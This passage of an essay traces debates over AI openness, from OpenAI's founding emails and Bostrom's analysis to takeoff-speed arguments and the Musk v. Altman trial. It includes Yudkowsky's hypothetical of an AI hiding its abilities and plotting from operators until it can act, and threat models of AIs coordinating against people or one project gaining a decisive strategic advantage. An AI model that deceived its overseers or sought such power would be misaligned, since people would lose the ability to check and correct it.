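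Alexander considered the case where Google builds an overwhelming AI in secret and takes over the world. He would have preferred constitutional government, but he did not think rule by Larry Page, Google's co-founder, was comparable to human extinction. That is reasonable if the ruler is mild, but Bostrom had worried about oppression that never ended. If openness lowered the chance of such a regime by 20 percentage points and raised the chance of extinction by 5, it would be worthwhile to anyone who thought the regime more than a quarter as bad as extinction. Neither Alexander nor the founders offered such figures, and without them it is hard to say whose argument was stronger.

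### The emails of 2 January 2016

On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, emailed Musk that open-sourcing AI was not "some sort of panacea" for safety and that there were good arguments that it might increase the risk to the world. He linked to Alexander's post, which he said explained some of those arguments well, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Hassabis was competing with OpenAI for researchers, so he had his own reasons to dislike its approach, but they don't affect the merits of Alexander's argument.

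Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, and Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer. Within an hour Sutskever replied that Alexander was concerned that if a hard takeoff happened, and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" to build the unsafe one. Sutskever did not dispute this, and wrote that as they got closer to building AI it would make sense "to start being less open". He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

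Outsiders know about this exchange because Musk sued OpenAI in early 2024, claiming that it had become in effect a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft (Metz and Ghaffary 2024, *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*). On 5 March, OpenAI (2024) replied by publishing several emails, including this exchange, to show that Musk had understood that the mission did not require open-sourcing advanced AI. The main text ends its quotation from Sutskever before his remark about recruitment. Altman's email of June 2015 came out through Musk's lawsuit, according to The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk*.

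Early copies of the January exchange hid the name of the person who wrote to Musk. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) printed a copy from the documents in *Musk v. Altman* that names Hassabis. The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *Musk vs. Altman*), and the jury rejected Musk's suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The collection is good evidence of what the founders wrote, but it may be missing other discussions because both sides released emails that suited their own case.

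Sutskever summarised Alexander fairly, including both of his conditions. But Sutskever's solution, to become less open as AI gets closer, is hard to apply in a hard takeoff, the case that worried Alexander. A laboratory has to know that it is close, and it may still think its AI is about as clever as a cow when it publishes the last result that someone else needs.

Sutskever also gave "open" a different meaning from the one Altman had given Levy three weeks earlier. Many AIs can restrain a bad one only if different people control them. A company could keep its science secret and let a hundred million people use its AI over the internet. All of them might benefit, but the company could cut off any of them and keep its strongest version for itself. It alone would hold the power, and people would have to trust whoever ran it to use that power well.

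## 2016 to 2018: Bostrom's analysis of openness, and OpenAI's move to publish less

In his email of January 2016, Sutskever proposed that OpenAI share its research at first and become less open later. That year Bostrom published *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which he directed, and a journal version followed in 2017. He knew of no earlier academic work that dealt directly with the subject. He thanked Hassabis and DeepMind's two other founders, among others, for comments.

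Bostrom treated openness as a matter of degree. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already presented their research at conferences and released some of their code. Even the most open laboratory could have been more open, for example by letting outsiders watch its meetings over a webcam. He therefore asked what would change if AI development became somewhat more open.

### A slightly earlier arrival

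Bostrom thought that openness would probably speed up AI development slightly. Any number of people can use a published algorithm at almost no cost, but a company that can't profit from its ideas has less reason to pay for research. It may still have some reason to do so. For example, a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore gains from its own deposits even if every rival copies the method. The best young researchers also want to publish to build their reputations, so an open laboratory can hire them more easily. Sutskever had given recruitment as his reason for sharing everything in the early years.

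Whether it is good for superintelligence to arrive earlier depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so if superintelligence could prevent most deaths, getting it a year sooner would save nearly that many people. Someone who gives future generations equal weight would care much more about whether the transition goes well, and an earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare for it. Bostrom also expected safety researchers to publish most of their work anyway, so more openness would mainly speed up everyone else. But he considered all these effects weak compared with the effect of openness on how close the race would be at the end.

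### Losing the chance to wait

Openness shortens the leader's lead, which matters most if some of the safety work has to come last. Bostrom gives the example of a control method that takes six extra months. Such a method may depend on details of the finished AI, in which case nobody can do the work in advance. The leader then has to stop improving its system to do the work, while rivals keep improving theirs.

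The number of rivals matters as well as how close they are. Suppose each rival independently has a 10% chance of being willing to skip the six months. The chance that at least one is willing is 10% with one rival, 65% with ten and 88% with twenty. Bostrom added that a larger group would find it harder to agree on a common delay.

Some safety measures reduce an AI's performance instead of delaying its development. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that runs 100 times slower than an unsafe one. If every project's AI doubles in speed each month, a project seven months ahead has an AI 128 times as fast as its nearest rival's, so it could switch to the safe design and still be slightly faster. With a two-month lead, its safe AI would run at 1/25 of the speed of the rival's unsafe one. The handicap might last only until researchers found a design that was both safe and fast. The leader might also use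 its time in front to help set up a singleton that could permanently prevent the use of fast, unsafe AI.

All this assumes that the leader would use its lead to work on safety. A leader that saw no danger would waste a nine-month lead as easily as a two-month one, and secrecy would only have protected its monopoly. A laboratory can also pause in a close race. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety, "at a real competitive cost" and without knowing whether other laboratories kept to comparable standards. A laboratory with a larger lead would have lost less by pausing.

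Bostrom acknowledged that someone who cares mainly about people alive today might still welcome a close race, which would make it more likely that many people get some share of the benefits.

### Why many AIs might not protect people

The founders hoped that many AIs of similar strength would contain a faulty one. Bostrom called this reasoning "quite problematic" as an argument for openness. Having many AIs doesn't ensure that they act in people's interests or stay under human control. Modern humans competed with one another while they shared the planet with other human species, and that competition did little to help the other species. The comparison is imperfect because Neanderthals did not design modern humans or choose their goals. It fits best if most AI developers fail to control their AIs.

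Openness also affects whether AIs fail together. AIs built from one template may share a flaw, and laboratories that can use the same published code have less reason to write their own. Openness might therefore increase the number of AIs while making them more alike, and Bostrom could not say whether they would be more varied overall.

AIs can also fail together without sharing a flaw. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Bostrom thought that AIs capable of planning, unlike those simple programs, might fail together in new ways and coordinate by means that people don't have. A balance among them might not last in any case, since one AI or coalition could make a breakthrough that gave it a decisive strategic advantage.

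He added that if having many AIs did help with control, it might be better for one developer to build them all, because it could make them equally strong, which rival laboratories cannot coordinate to do. But that developer would then own all the AIs, which is the concentration of power that OpenAI's founders wanted to avoid.

### Assumptions under which the argument would work

Bostrom tried to construct a case in which openness would help with control. In this case, AIs would keep one another in check as long as they had different goals, even if they shared a design. Different developers would give their AIs different goals on their own, since each wants an AI that works for its maker. A single developer would have no such reason to vary its AIs' goals, because an AI with somebody else's goal would work partly against its owner. The variety of goals needed for safety would then come only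 from having many developers.

If, in addition, no AI or coalition is strong enough to seize control, the AIs would have to compete for customers and investors by offering them good terms, much as companies do.

These assumptions are hard to meet. AIs with different goals can still share an interest in pushing people aside, just as rival farmers can share an interest in clearing a forest. A shared flaw in how the AIs acquire goals could also remove the variety, leaving none of them with the goal its maker intended.

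Companies compete for customers instead of robbing them partly because there are courts and police. Bostrom doubted that a balance among AIs would last, or that people would do well under it, without a state powerful enough to regulate the AIs. He compared a world without such a state to seventeenth-century Europe, with the AIs as the strong states and human populations as small principalities hoping to join the winning side. Many principalities survived, but the Thirty Years' War killed a large part of the population in some of them.

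A state that can police the strongest AIs has to be stronger than they are, presumably because it has powerful AIs of its own. A single such state covering the world would be a singleton, which openness makes less likely. If there were several, each could keep order within its borders while they restrained one another. People's safety would then depend on a balance of power among governments, which giving everyone an AI would not create.

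### Whether hardware or ideas are scarce

OpenAI's founders also wanted to keep a small group from controlling the future. Bostrom thought openness would probably help prevent this in general, but he found that its effect on who wins depends on what is scarce near the end of the race.

If computing power is scarce, projects with the same algorithms compete on hardware. Hardware is for sale, many countries have some, and governments can partly control it, so influence over AI would roughly follow existing wealth and power. Bostrom thought a single company was less likely to get most of the world's computing power than to make a crucial discovery alone. People who trust existing governments and electorates more than whichever laboratory happens to make such a discovery might therefore prefer openness.

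If ideas are scarce and hardware is plentiful, openness favours small groups. Bostrom illustrated this in an endnote with a model he called too simple to be realistic. In the model, building an AI takes k key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate r. Someone working alone for y years has a chance p = 1 − e^(−ry) of finding a given idea and p^k of finding them all. For a team of n researchers, the chances are q = 1 − e^(−rny) and q^k. The team is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely to find them all, and this ratio grows rapidly with the number of ideas the team has to find for itself.

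For example, suppose p is 1% and the AI needs three ideas. The table compares a team of a hundred people with a hundred people who each work alone.

| Situation | Chance that the team succeeds | Chance that at least one of the hundred succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works in secret and needs all three ideas | 25% | 0.01% |
| Two ideas are public and one remains | 63% | 63% |

Under secrecy, the team is about 2,500 times as likely to succeed as all the others put together. Once two of the ideas are public, its size gives it no advantage over a hundred people working separately, and the winner could be one person no government is watching. That person would still need enough hardware to run the resulting AI, so this danger depends on a hardware overhang.

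Bostrom did not know which would be scarce, but in July 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that hardware determined which breakthroughs were possible. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000 graphics processors, while Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, told Musk that Google could copy any published advance almost immediately and use it at a scale that OpenAI could not reach. He argued that a laboratory that could not compete but kept publishing might therefore be helping Google "for free".

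Karpathy was recommending that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla, his employer, but his point about Google holds without that recommendation. In 2015 the founders had presented publication as a defence against a dominant company. But if hardware is scarce, a better idea is the one advantage a small laboratory might have over a large one, and publication removes that advantage.

### Deciding separately what to share

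Bostrom still favoured some kinds of openness. He thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good, as long as it didn't reveal too much else. A laboratory gets plenty of evidence about whether its AI is capable, but its staff can more easily deceive themselves about whether it is safe, so outside critics may help more with safety than with capability. He also favoured openness about a project's goals and about who governs it, which might reassure competitors.

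In Bostrom's analysis, openness about capabilities had mixed effects. It would let a government see when to take over a project and give everyone more time to prepare. However, in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know one another's capabilities may take fewer precautions. Openness about code would make a government takeover harder, because AI would be spread over more places and there would be less secret material to seize.

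In August 2016 Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wrote *Clopen AI*, whose title combines "closed" and "open". She took up the distinction between strategic information, such as goals and forecasts, and technical information, such as papers, data and code, and argued that technical information should be divided too. Researchers need papers and data more than code, and these are less dangerous to share, because it is hard to rebuild a working system from a paper when much depends on settings found by trial and error.

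She thought it would be extremely unsafe to release all the code for a general AI, since anyone with enough computing power could run it and nobody could easily shut it down. She also thought it would be impractical to release none, because researchers want recognition and need to check one another's results. As a compromise, she proposed publishing the objective function, the code that specifies a system's goal, and withholding the optimization code that makes the system good at achieving that goal. The public could then see, for instance, that a hospital's AI gives beds to the sickest patients, without getting the means to build a powerful AI.

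Publishing the objective would help with the political problem, because people could object to a goal that served only a few. It would help less with the control problem, since a trained AI may learn to pursue something other than the objective its designers wrote. Outsiders would also have to trust that the laboratory was using the code it published. Krakovna recognised that what a company shares is hard to verify, but saw little harm in the leading companies agreeing on guidelines.

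### A promise that can be withdrawn

Sutskever's plan was to be open at first and close later. Bostrom saw the appeal of this. If advanced AI is still far off, anything a laboratory publishes now will probably have spread by the final stage of development anyway, so early openness does little to make the race closer. A project could benefit from sharing for years and then close at the right moment.

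He pointed out, however, that keeping this option would remove one of the main reasons for openness, the hope of preventing a monopoly. Openness that a laboratory can withdraw "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to share advanced AI. A rival deciding whether to cut corners wants to know what will happen if it loses the race. It learns little about that from papers the laboratory published ten years before the race ends, and if it knows the laboratory intends to close, it has good reason to expect the laboratory to keep advanced AI to itself.

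Bostrom also noted that switching from closed to open might be easier than the reverse. A laboratory can't take back a paper once it has been published. This favours starting closed, although a closed laboratory would lose the recruits that Sutskever wanted.

OpenAI disclosed some of its plan. In March 2016 Brockman sent Musk the answers he proposed to give *Wired*. He wrote that giving research away was best in the short term, but that it might later be better to delay sharing a potentially dangerous technology. He also repeated the argument that many agents of similar capability could keep a bad actor in check. But once a laboratory stops sharing its research, its publications no longer help to produce those agents.

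A promise to share is more believable if it is hard to break. Bostrom suggested that competing developers might own stock in one another, run joint research ventures, or let a trusted neutral party monitor their progress. If two laboratories each owned a fifth of the other, the loser would still collect a fifth of the winner's profits, regardless of what either had published. Winning would then matter less to each, so both could be more cautious.

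### The fear of a single winner inside OpenAI

The fear of one dominant AI continued to shape OpenAI's decisions after the launch. In February 2016 Musk wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress, and that a DeepMind win would be very bad news given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes the message. A few days earlier Musk had guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though he admitted that he preferred to overestimate competitors.

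That preference carries a risk. Hanson had warned in 2008 that people who expect a rival to take everything tend to start racing it. Musk used the threat to press for faster work and higher pay offers. His email described DeepMind's outlook in his own words, so it is good evidence of his fears but weak evidence of DeepMind's intentions. AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026) reported his testimony that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent".

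By the summer of 2017 the founders thought a nonprofit could not raise enough money for the computers they needed. They discussed forming a company, and Musk wanted initial control of it. He wrote on 13 September that his control would diminish quickly and that he wanted to end up with about a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen.

On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" (artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most of what people can). They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, so they thought it made no sense to adopt a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They noted that he denied wanting to control the final AGI but had treated absolute control as extremely important in the negotiations. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why the title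 of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough, and the founders kept the nonprofit for the time being.

Altman described the same talks in court in 2026. According to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk made ‘hair-raising’ demands for control of OpenAI, Sam Altman testifies* (2026), he said that Musk at one point asked for 90% of the equity and suggested that control might pass to his children if he died. Altman said that nobody should control AGI alone, "no matter how good their intents are". *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reported that he doubted Musk's assurances because, in Altman's experience, founders of successful companies rarely give up power. Altman was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit, so the 2017 emails are better evidence. They support Altman's account of the dispute over control,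 but also show that his colleagues distrusted him.

The quarrel was a small example of Bostrom's political problem. It matters less who runs a laboratory that publishes everything, because others can use its work. But whoever runs a laboratory that plans to keep its most advanced work to itself may decide how the world's most powerful AI is used. The founders' plan to become less open therefore made control of OpenAI much more valuable. Musk left the board in February 2018, a few weeks after telling the others that OpenAI was certain to fail relative to Google.

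### The 2018 Charter

In a short charter of principles published in April 2018, OpenAI said that it was publishing most of its AI research, but expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing in the future. It expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The charter made Sutskever's plan public, and it separated safety research from other work much as Bostrom had. OpenAI did not specify what would be a reason to stop publishing, or who would decide.

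OpenAI changed its tax filings at about the same time. Fortune (2026) found that in 2016 and 2017 OpenAI had said in them that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities". The programmer Simon Willison noted that the filing for 2018 left out this part of the mission. If "plans and capabilities" meant information about what OpenAI intended and what its systems could do, OpenAI had dropped a commitment to a kind of openness that Bostrom mostly favoured. But the phrase could also have meant the systems themselves.

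In its Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a competition with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

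In the race model, teams skip safety work only to beat one another. If one of two teams joins the other, the combined team has no rival, and so no reason to skip it. The promise might also reassure a careful leading team, which would no longer need to fear that OpenAI would overtake it by neglecting safety.

But the promise is hard to reconcile with Altman's 2015 argument that nothing could counteract a single dominant AI that went wrong. By joining the leader, OpenAI would make a single dominant AI more likely. The Charter relied instead on the good character of the leading project, which, like Drexler's leading force, would have to stay responsible after it had won.

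OpenAI would also judge whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to success. Bostrom had remarked that most groups probably regard themselves as exceptionally altruistic and safety-oriented, whether or not they are. A laboratory that sees itself this way will seldom decide that a rival deserves its help. The founders' feelings about DeepMind in 2016 and 2017 suggest they would not have given it the benefit of the doubt.

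In April 2026, Altman set out five new principles for OpenAI in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He wrote that it would be much better for people to hold decentralised power over AI than for a few companies to control superintelligence. As Desmarais (2026) observed in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, he did not repeat the Charter's promise to step aside for a safer rival, although the Charter remained on OpenAI's website. But he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further.

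## 2018 to 2026: How the assumptions about speed and lead have held up

Sutskever's plan to share research early and close later works only if a laboratory can tell when the last stage has begun and still has time to act. That depends on how quickly AI passes through the human range and how far ahead the leading project is when it does. After 2018, researchers restated the old claims about speed as testable predictions and compared the predictions of 2008 with what had happened. They also questioned whether a slow takeoff would leave many winners.

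### A test for a slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, who had doubted in 2014 that one firm could outgrow the world, became the main defender of a gradual takeoff. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) contrasted a fast takeoff, in which a small group makes a breakthrough, with a continuous and widely distributed acceleration. He expected the acceleration, because it is usually easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If many companies are trying to build an AI that can do all of science, he argued, one of them will first build an AI that does science rather badly, and even that AI will change the world. He thought the history of technology supported this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

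*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows a little under 3% a year and doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano therefore expected several years of extremely fast growth before anything like Yudkowsky's foom.

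Christiano's "slow" takeoff can be much faster than Bostrom's. Bostrom's lasts decades or centuries, whereas an economy that doubles in four years and then in one could complete its takeoff within a few years. Bostrom would have called that moderate, and he thought a moderate takeoff could produce either one winner or several. So even if Christiano is right about speed, power might not stay divided.

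The test also has a weakness, which *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out. Steady AI progress can still count as a fast takeoff if AI is too small a part of the economy to matter until shortly before it becomes nearly all of it. Suppose AI produces a thousandth of world output and the rest of the economy grows at 3% a year. If AI's output triples every year, the first four-year doubling of world output ends about two months before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff just counts as slow. If AI's output grows tenfold every year, the one-year doubling begins about ten months before any four-year doubling is complete, so the takeoff counts as fast. Neither case contains a breakthrough, since AI's output grows at a constant rate in each.

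World output can also fail to reflect progress that stays inside laboratories. If companies use their best AIs mainly to write better AI software, research might speed up enormously for a year while farms, hospitals and building sites carry on much as before, and a government that relied on growth figures would get no warning.

### The exchange of 2021

In September 2021, Yudkowsky posted his objections to Christiano's essay in an online chat as he read it. He expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everybody within seconds, so there would be no boom to measure beforehand.

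He gave two reasons why useful AI might not show up in the economy first. One was regulation. An AI might drive well years before any government allowed it on the roads, but an AI that destroyed the world would not need government approval. The other was deception. If an AI's IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and the AI reckons it needs 800 to build a weapon that people could not resist, its best plan is to seem harmless for a year. Yudkowsky added that an AI able to hide 95% of its plotting would do nothing, because its operators would catch it, while an AI able to hide all of it could act, so a small gain in ability would cause an abrupt change in behaviour.

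He also argued that a machine with 95% of the necessary ideas need not have even a tenth of the effect of one with all of them. No currency launched a year before Bitcoin had most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The first aeroplane to fly was not a larger version of one that almost flew.

Christiano replied that such jumps happen mostly where nobody has been trying. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains this with the example of a company that makes excellent products but forgot to hire a sales department. When it finally hires one, sales rise from almost nothing to millions overnight. Christiano explained the gap between chimpanzees and people in the same way, and he expected AI companies to pick up easy gains as soon as they appeared. By the same reasoning, an AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is excellent at it.

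This argument is persuasive where many well-funded companies are looking for the same thing. It is less persuasive about deception, because if an AI hides its abilities, no one can see the slightly worse versions and learn from them. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

### Evidence about speed

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something they could bet on and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. If an AI did win gold by then, anyone who had been undecided between them should have come to see Yudkowsky's view as twice as likely to be right as Christiano's.

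In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google claimed gold-medal-level results at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI tested its model under the rules for human contestants, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, and said it had used only general-purpose techniques. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought this did not yet meet the terms of the bet but came close to a win for Yudkowsky.

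The outcome of the bet is modest evidence about takeoff, and better evidence about how soon AI would improve than about how abruptly. AI had learned mathematics faster than Christiano expected, which makes it more likely that powerful AI will arrive early. But a Google system had reached silver-medal standard a year before, so a slightly worse system did come first, as his theory predicts.

Revenue is another test. Someone who expects a fast takeoff might think that general AI systems will earn between $10 million and $10 trillion a year before the explosion, with each tenfold step in that range equally likely. Christiano's theory implies that revenue will pass through the whole range. If revenue reaches $10 billion without an explosion, half of those steps are ruled out, and the odds of a slow takeoff should double. At $100 billion, they should be three times the original odds. AI companies'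 revenue passed $10 billion in 2025 and kept growing.

A believer in fast takeoff can reject the calculation by arguing that language models are ordinary useful software, and that truly general AI will need something else, such as the ability to form new concepts and correct its own mistakes indefinitely without going astray. A theory about that kind of AI does not predict what chatbots earn, just as conservation of energy does not predict how quickly tritium decays. This position is coherent, but it gets harder to hold as language models take over more of the work that was supposed to need general intelligence.

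The work that matters most for foom is AI research, and forecasters have started to give dates for when AI will take it over. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the *AI 2027* forecast, works with colleagues on a model of timelines and takeoff. In a 2026 update, three months after publishing the model, AI Futures Project reported that he now expected an "automated coder", an AI able to do all of a leading laboratory's programming, earlier than his previous median of late 2029. This is a forecast by people who already expected rapid progress, so it is weaker evidence than a measurement, but they explained how new information had changed their minds.

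Automating part of the research does not speed up all of it equally. If AI did some of the work instantly, people might still do the rest at their old pace.

| Share of the work AI does | Speed of research compared with before |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Automating the first half of a laboratory's work only doubles its pace, while going from 90% to 99% automated multiplies it by ten. A laboratory could therefore automate its work at a steady rate for years and see most of the acceleration at the end, as Yudkowsky expected. But the last part of the work may be the hardest to automate. Experiments need computers, and a thousand AI researchers sharing the same machines would spend much of their time waiting. Even a hundredfold speed-up would fade if each improvement made the next one harder to find by more than it sped up the search, as in the calculation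 about Yudkowsky's 2013 report.

### Scoring the predictions of 2008

It is easier to judge whether gains stay with one project, because Hanson and Yudkowsky made predictions about it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* searched about 700 pages of their debate for claims that later events could settle. It concluded, from a small number of cases, that Hanson had probably done a little better.

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, Lenat's database, since modern AI systems import nothing from it. He was also right that AI would come before brain emulation, although he and Robin Hanson had both been unsure about dates.

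Hanson did better than Yudkowsky on the predictions most relevant to whether there would be a single winner. Hanson had expected designs to converge as the field matured, while Yudkowsky had expected each AI's improvements to stay with that AI because its rivals would work in incompatible ways. Most leading systems now use one design, the transformer, and a better transformer helps with speech, images and text, whoever invented it.

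He had also expected clever algorithms to matter far more than hardware. In 2008 he estimated that a mind about as capable as a human one could probably run on a desktop computer of that year, and perhaps on one from 1996. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, took off in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition program. Its makers used graphics processors, which let them build a much larger network than they otherwise could have. Over the next eight years, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months.

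Readers of the review disputed some of this. One argued that two language models still can't exchange what they have learned, except when one trains on the other's output. Another said that laboratories mostly train each system from scratch and reuse little, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than Hanson's. A third pointed out that some models match others ten times their size, so algorithms still matter a lot. But these objections mostly concern exchanges between AIs. Whether there is a single winner depends more on whether people can carry good ideas from one project to another, and they plainly did so for most of this period.

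The evidence is mixed on whether human knowledge or a better design matters more. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program, learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games, and Yudkowsky took this as support for his side. DeepMind's later program for the more complicated game StarCraft II needed human data to get started, and language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Google's paper on PaLM 2, a language model, listed 18 authors for the data, more than for the architecture. This reliance on human data favours Hanson, since any well-funded rival can collect much the same data.

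Yudkowsky drew a different lesson. He wrote in September 2021 that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had defended against Hanson, and that reality could be more extreme than the claims he felt sure of. He also remembered telling Hanson that people can design cars without a brain region specialised for it, which suggested that general ability might need fewer specialised parts than Hanson thought. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that a search of the debate did not find this argument. Even if he did make it, fast and general progress across a whole industry would support his views on speed and generality but not his view that one project would keep the gains.

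Hanson's success needs two qualifications. First, ideas spread while laboratories published most of their work, and OpenAI was planning to publish less as early as 2018. Leaks and staff who change jobs would still spread some discoveries, but more slowly. Second, the cost of computing power rules out the small team in a basement that Yudkowsky imagined, but it leaves the largest systems to the few companies and governments that can afford them. AI development is spread across more projects than it would be in a foom, but it is more concentrated than OpenAI's founders hoped.

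### What a six-month lead is worth

Comparing closed models with open-weights models gives a rough figure for the size of the lead. Anyone can download an open-weights model, because its maker publishes the weights, the numbers it learned in training. Scott Alexander returned to the subject of openness in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), where he estimated that the best closed models were about six months ahead of the best open ones and had been for several years.

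The maker of the best open model is a competitor, so by this measure the second project is at most about six months behind the first. The gap between the two best closed laboratories is probably shorter. The six-month figure covers only released models, however, and a company that keeps its strongest AI for its own researchers may be further ahead than outsiders can tell.

The formula from the earlier illustration with sixteen weeks gives these ratios for a lead of six months.

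| Capability doubles every | Doublings in six months | Leader's capability relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|
| Four years | 0.125 | 1.1 |
| One year | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Two months | 3 | 8 |
| Two weeks | 13 | about 8,000 |

The first two rows use the doubling times in Christiano's test. If power grew in step with world output, a project six months ahead would be 9% stronger than its nearest rival during the four-year doubling and 41% stronger during the one-year doubling, neither of which is enough to rule the world. A thousandfold advantage would require capability to double about every eighteen days for six months, without rivals stealing or copying anything in that time.

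The formula assumes that power is proportional to capability, which may be badly wrong. A chess player with a 41% advantage in skill might win nearly every game. Kokotajlo starts from this possibility when he argues that even a soft takeoff could produce a single winner.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only ten to a hundred times as fast. He then asked how large a lead would have been decisive during the Industrial Revolution itself. Iron steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships made those obsolete in turn, until one new ship could defeat a whole fleet of the old type. He thought the Germany of 1939 would have had an excellent chance against the entire world of 1910.

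If a thirty-year lead was decisive at the old speed, a lead of somewhere between four months and three years would be decisive at the new one. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world, although the project might choose not to use it.

Critics of Bostrom had objected that one project would need to out-invent everyone else combined. Kokotajlo answered that it would only need to hoard more discoveries than anyone else, because it could use everybody's published discoveries as well as its own secret ones. He also expected leaks to speed up less than research, since spies and disgruntled employees would still work at human speed. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its bomb four years after the United States.

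Christiano replied in the comments that a project which sold nothing would fall behind. It would need chips, electricity and money from an explosively growing economy, and competitors that sold their technology would soon have far more of all three. Another commenter suggested that a company could sell access to its AI without revealing how it works, much as Google sells advertising on its search engine while keeping the engine's methods secret. Kokotajlo added that a government could tax the booming economy and spend the money on a secret project. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could.

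Within a few months, Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake. He had confused a lead measured in discoveries with a lead measured in time. If everybody starts making discoveries ten times as fast, a rival can close the same gap in discoveries in a tenth of the time. He compared the projects to two cars accelerating onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but if one joined three seconds before the other, it stays three seconds ahead. If most of each car's acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both equally, the gap in time shrinks.

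Suppose the world made 100 important discoveries a year at the old speed, so that a thirty-year lead meant being 3,000 discoveries ahead. A project starts with a one-year lead, or 100 discoveries, and keeps everything it finds secret while all its rivals publish. Once the world speeds up tenfold, its original lead shrinks to about five weeks. The table shows how long the project needs to build up 3,000 secret discoveries.

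| Project's share of the world's discoveries | Progress ten times as fast | Progress a hundred times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 years | 2.9 years |
| 30% | 9.7 years | about one year |

With a tenth of the world's research, the project would probably run out of time, because the takeoff would end or a secret would leak. Kokotajlo still thought that a company with 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage. These figures make that plausible only near the fast end of his range. So the risk is greatest when research is both very fast and concentrated in a few places, even if no project ever does most of it.

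In the illustration, the rivals publish everything, but the leader still extends its lead because it reads their papers too. Only the leader's own publications would narrow the gap. Karpathy warned Musk of something similar in 2018, when he said that a small laboratory's papers were helping Google.

### When a slow takeoff ends with one winner

The Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord had set out the older view that a slow takeoff favours many winners. A company that developed advanced AI commercially would probably license copies for many uses, and competitors would have time to catch up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought such a world would stay closer to the existing balance of power and depend less on the good behaviour of any single AI.

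Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model casts doubt on the link between takeoff speed and a single winner, because its outcome does not depend on how long the takeoff lasts. The model compares the time the leader needs to attack with the follower's lag and the time the follower needs to prepare a defence. One winner is certain if the lag alone is longer than the attack time, or if defence takes longer to prepare than attack.

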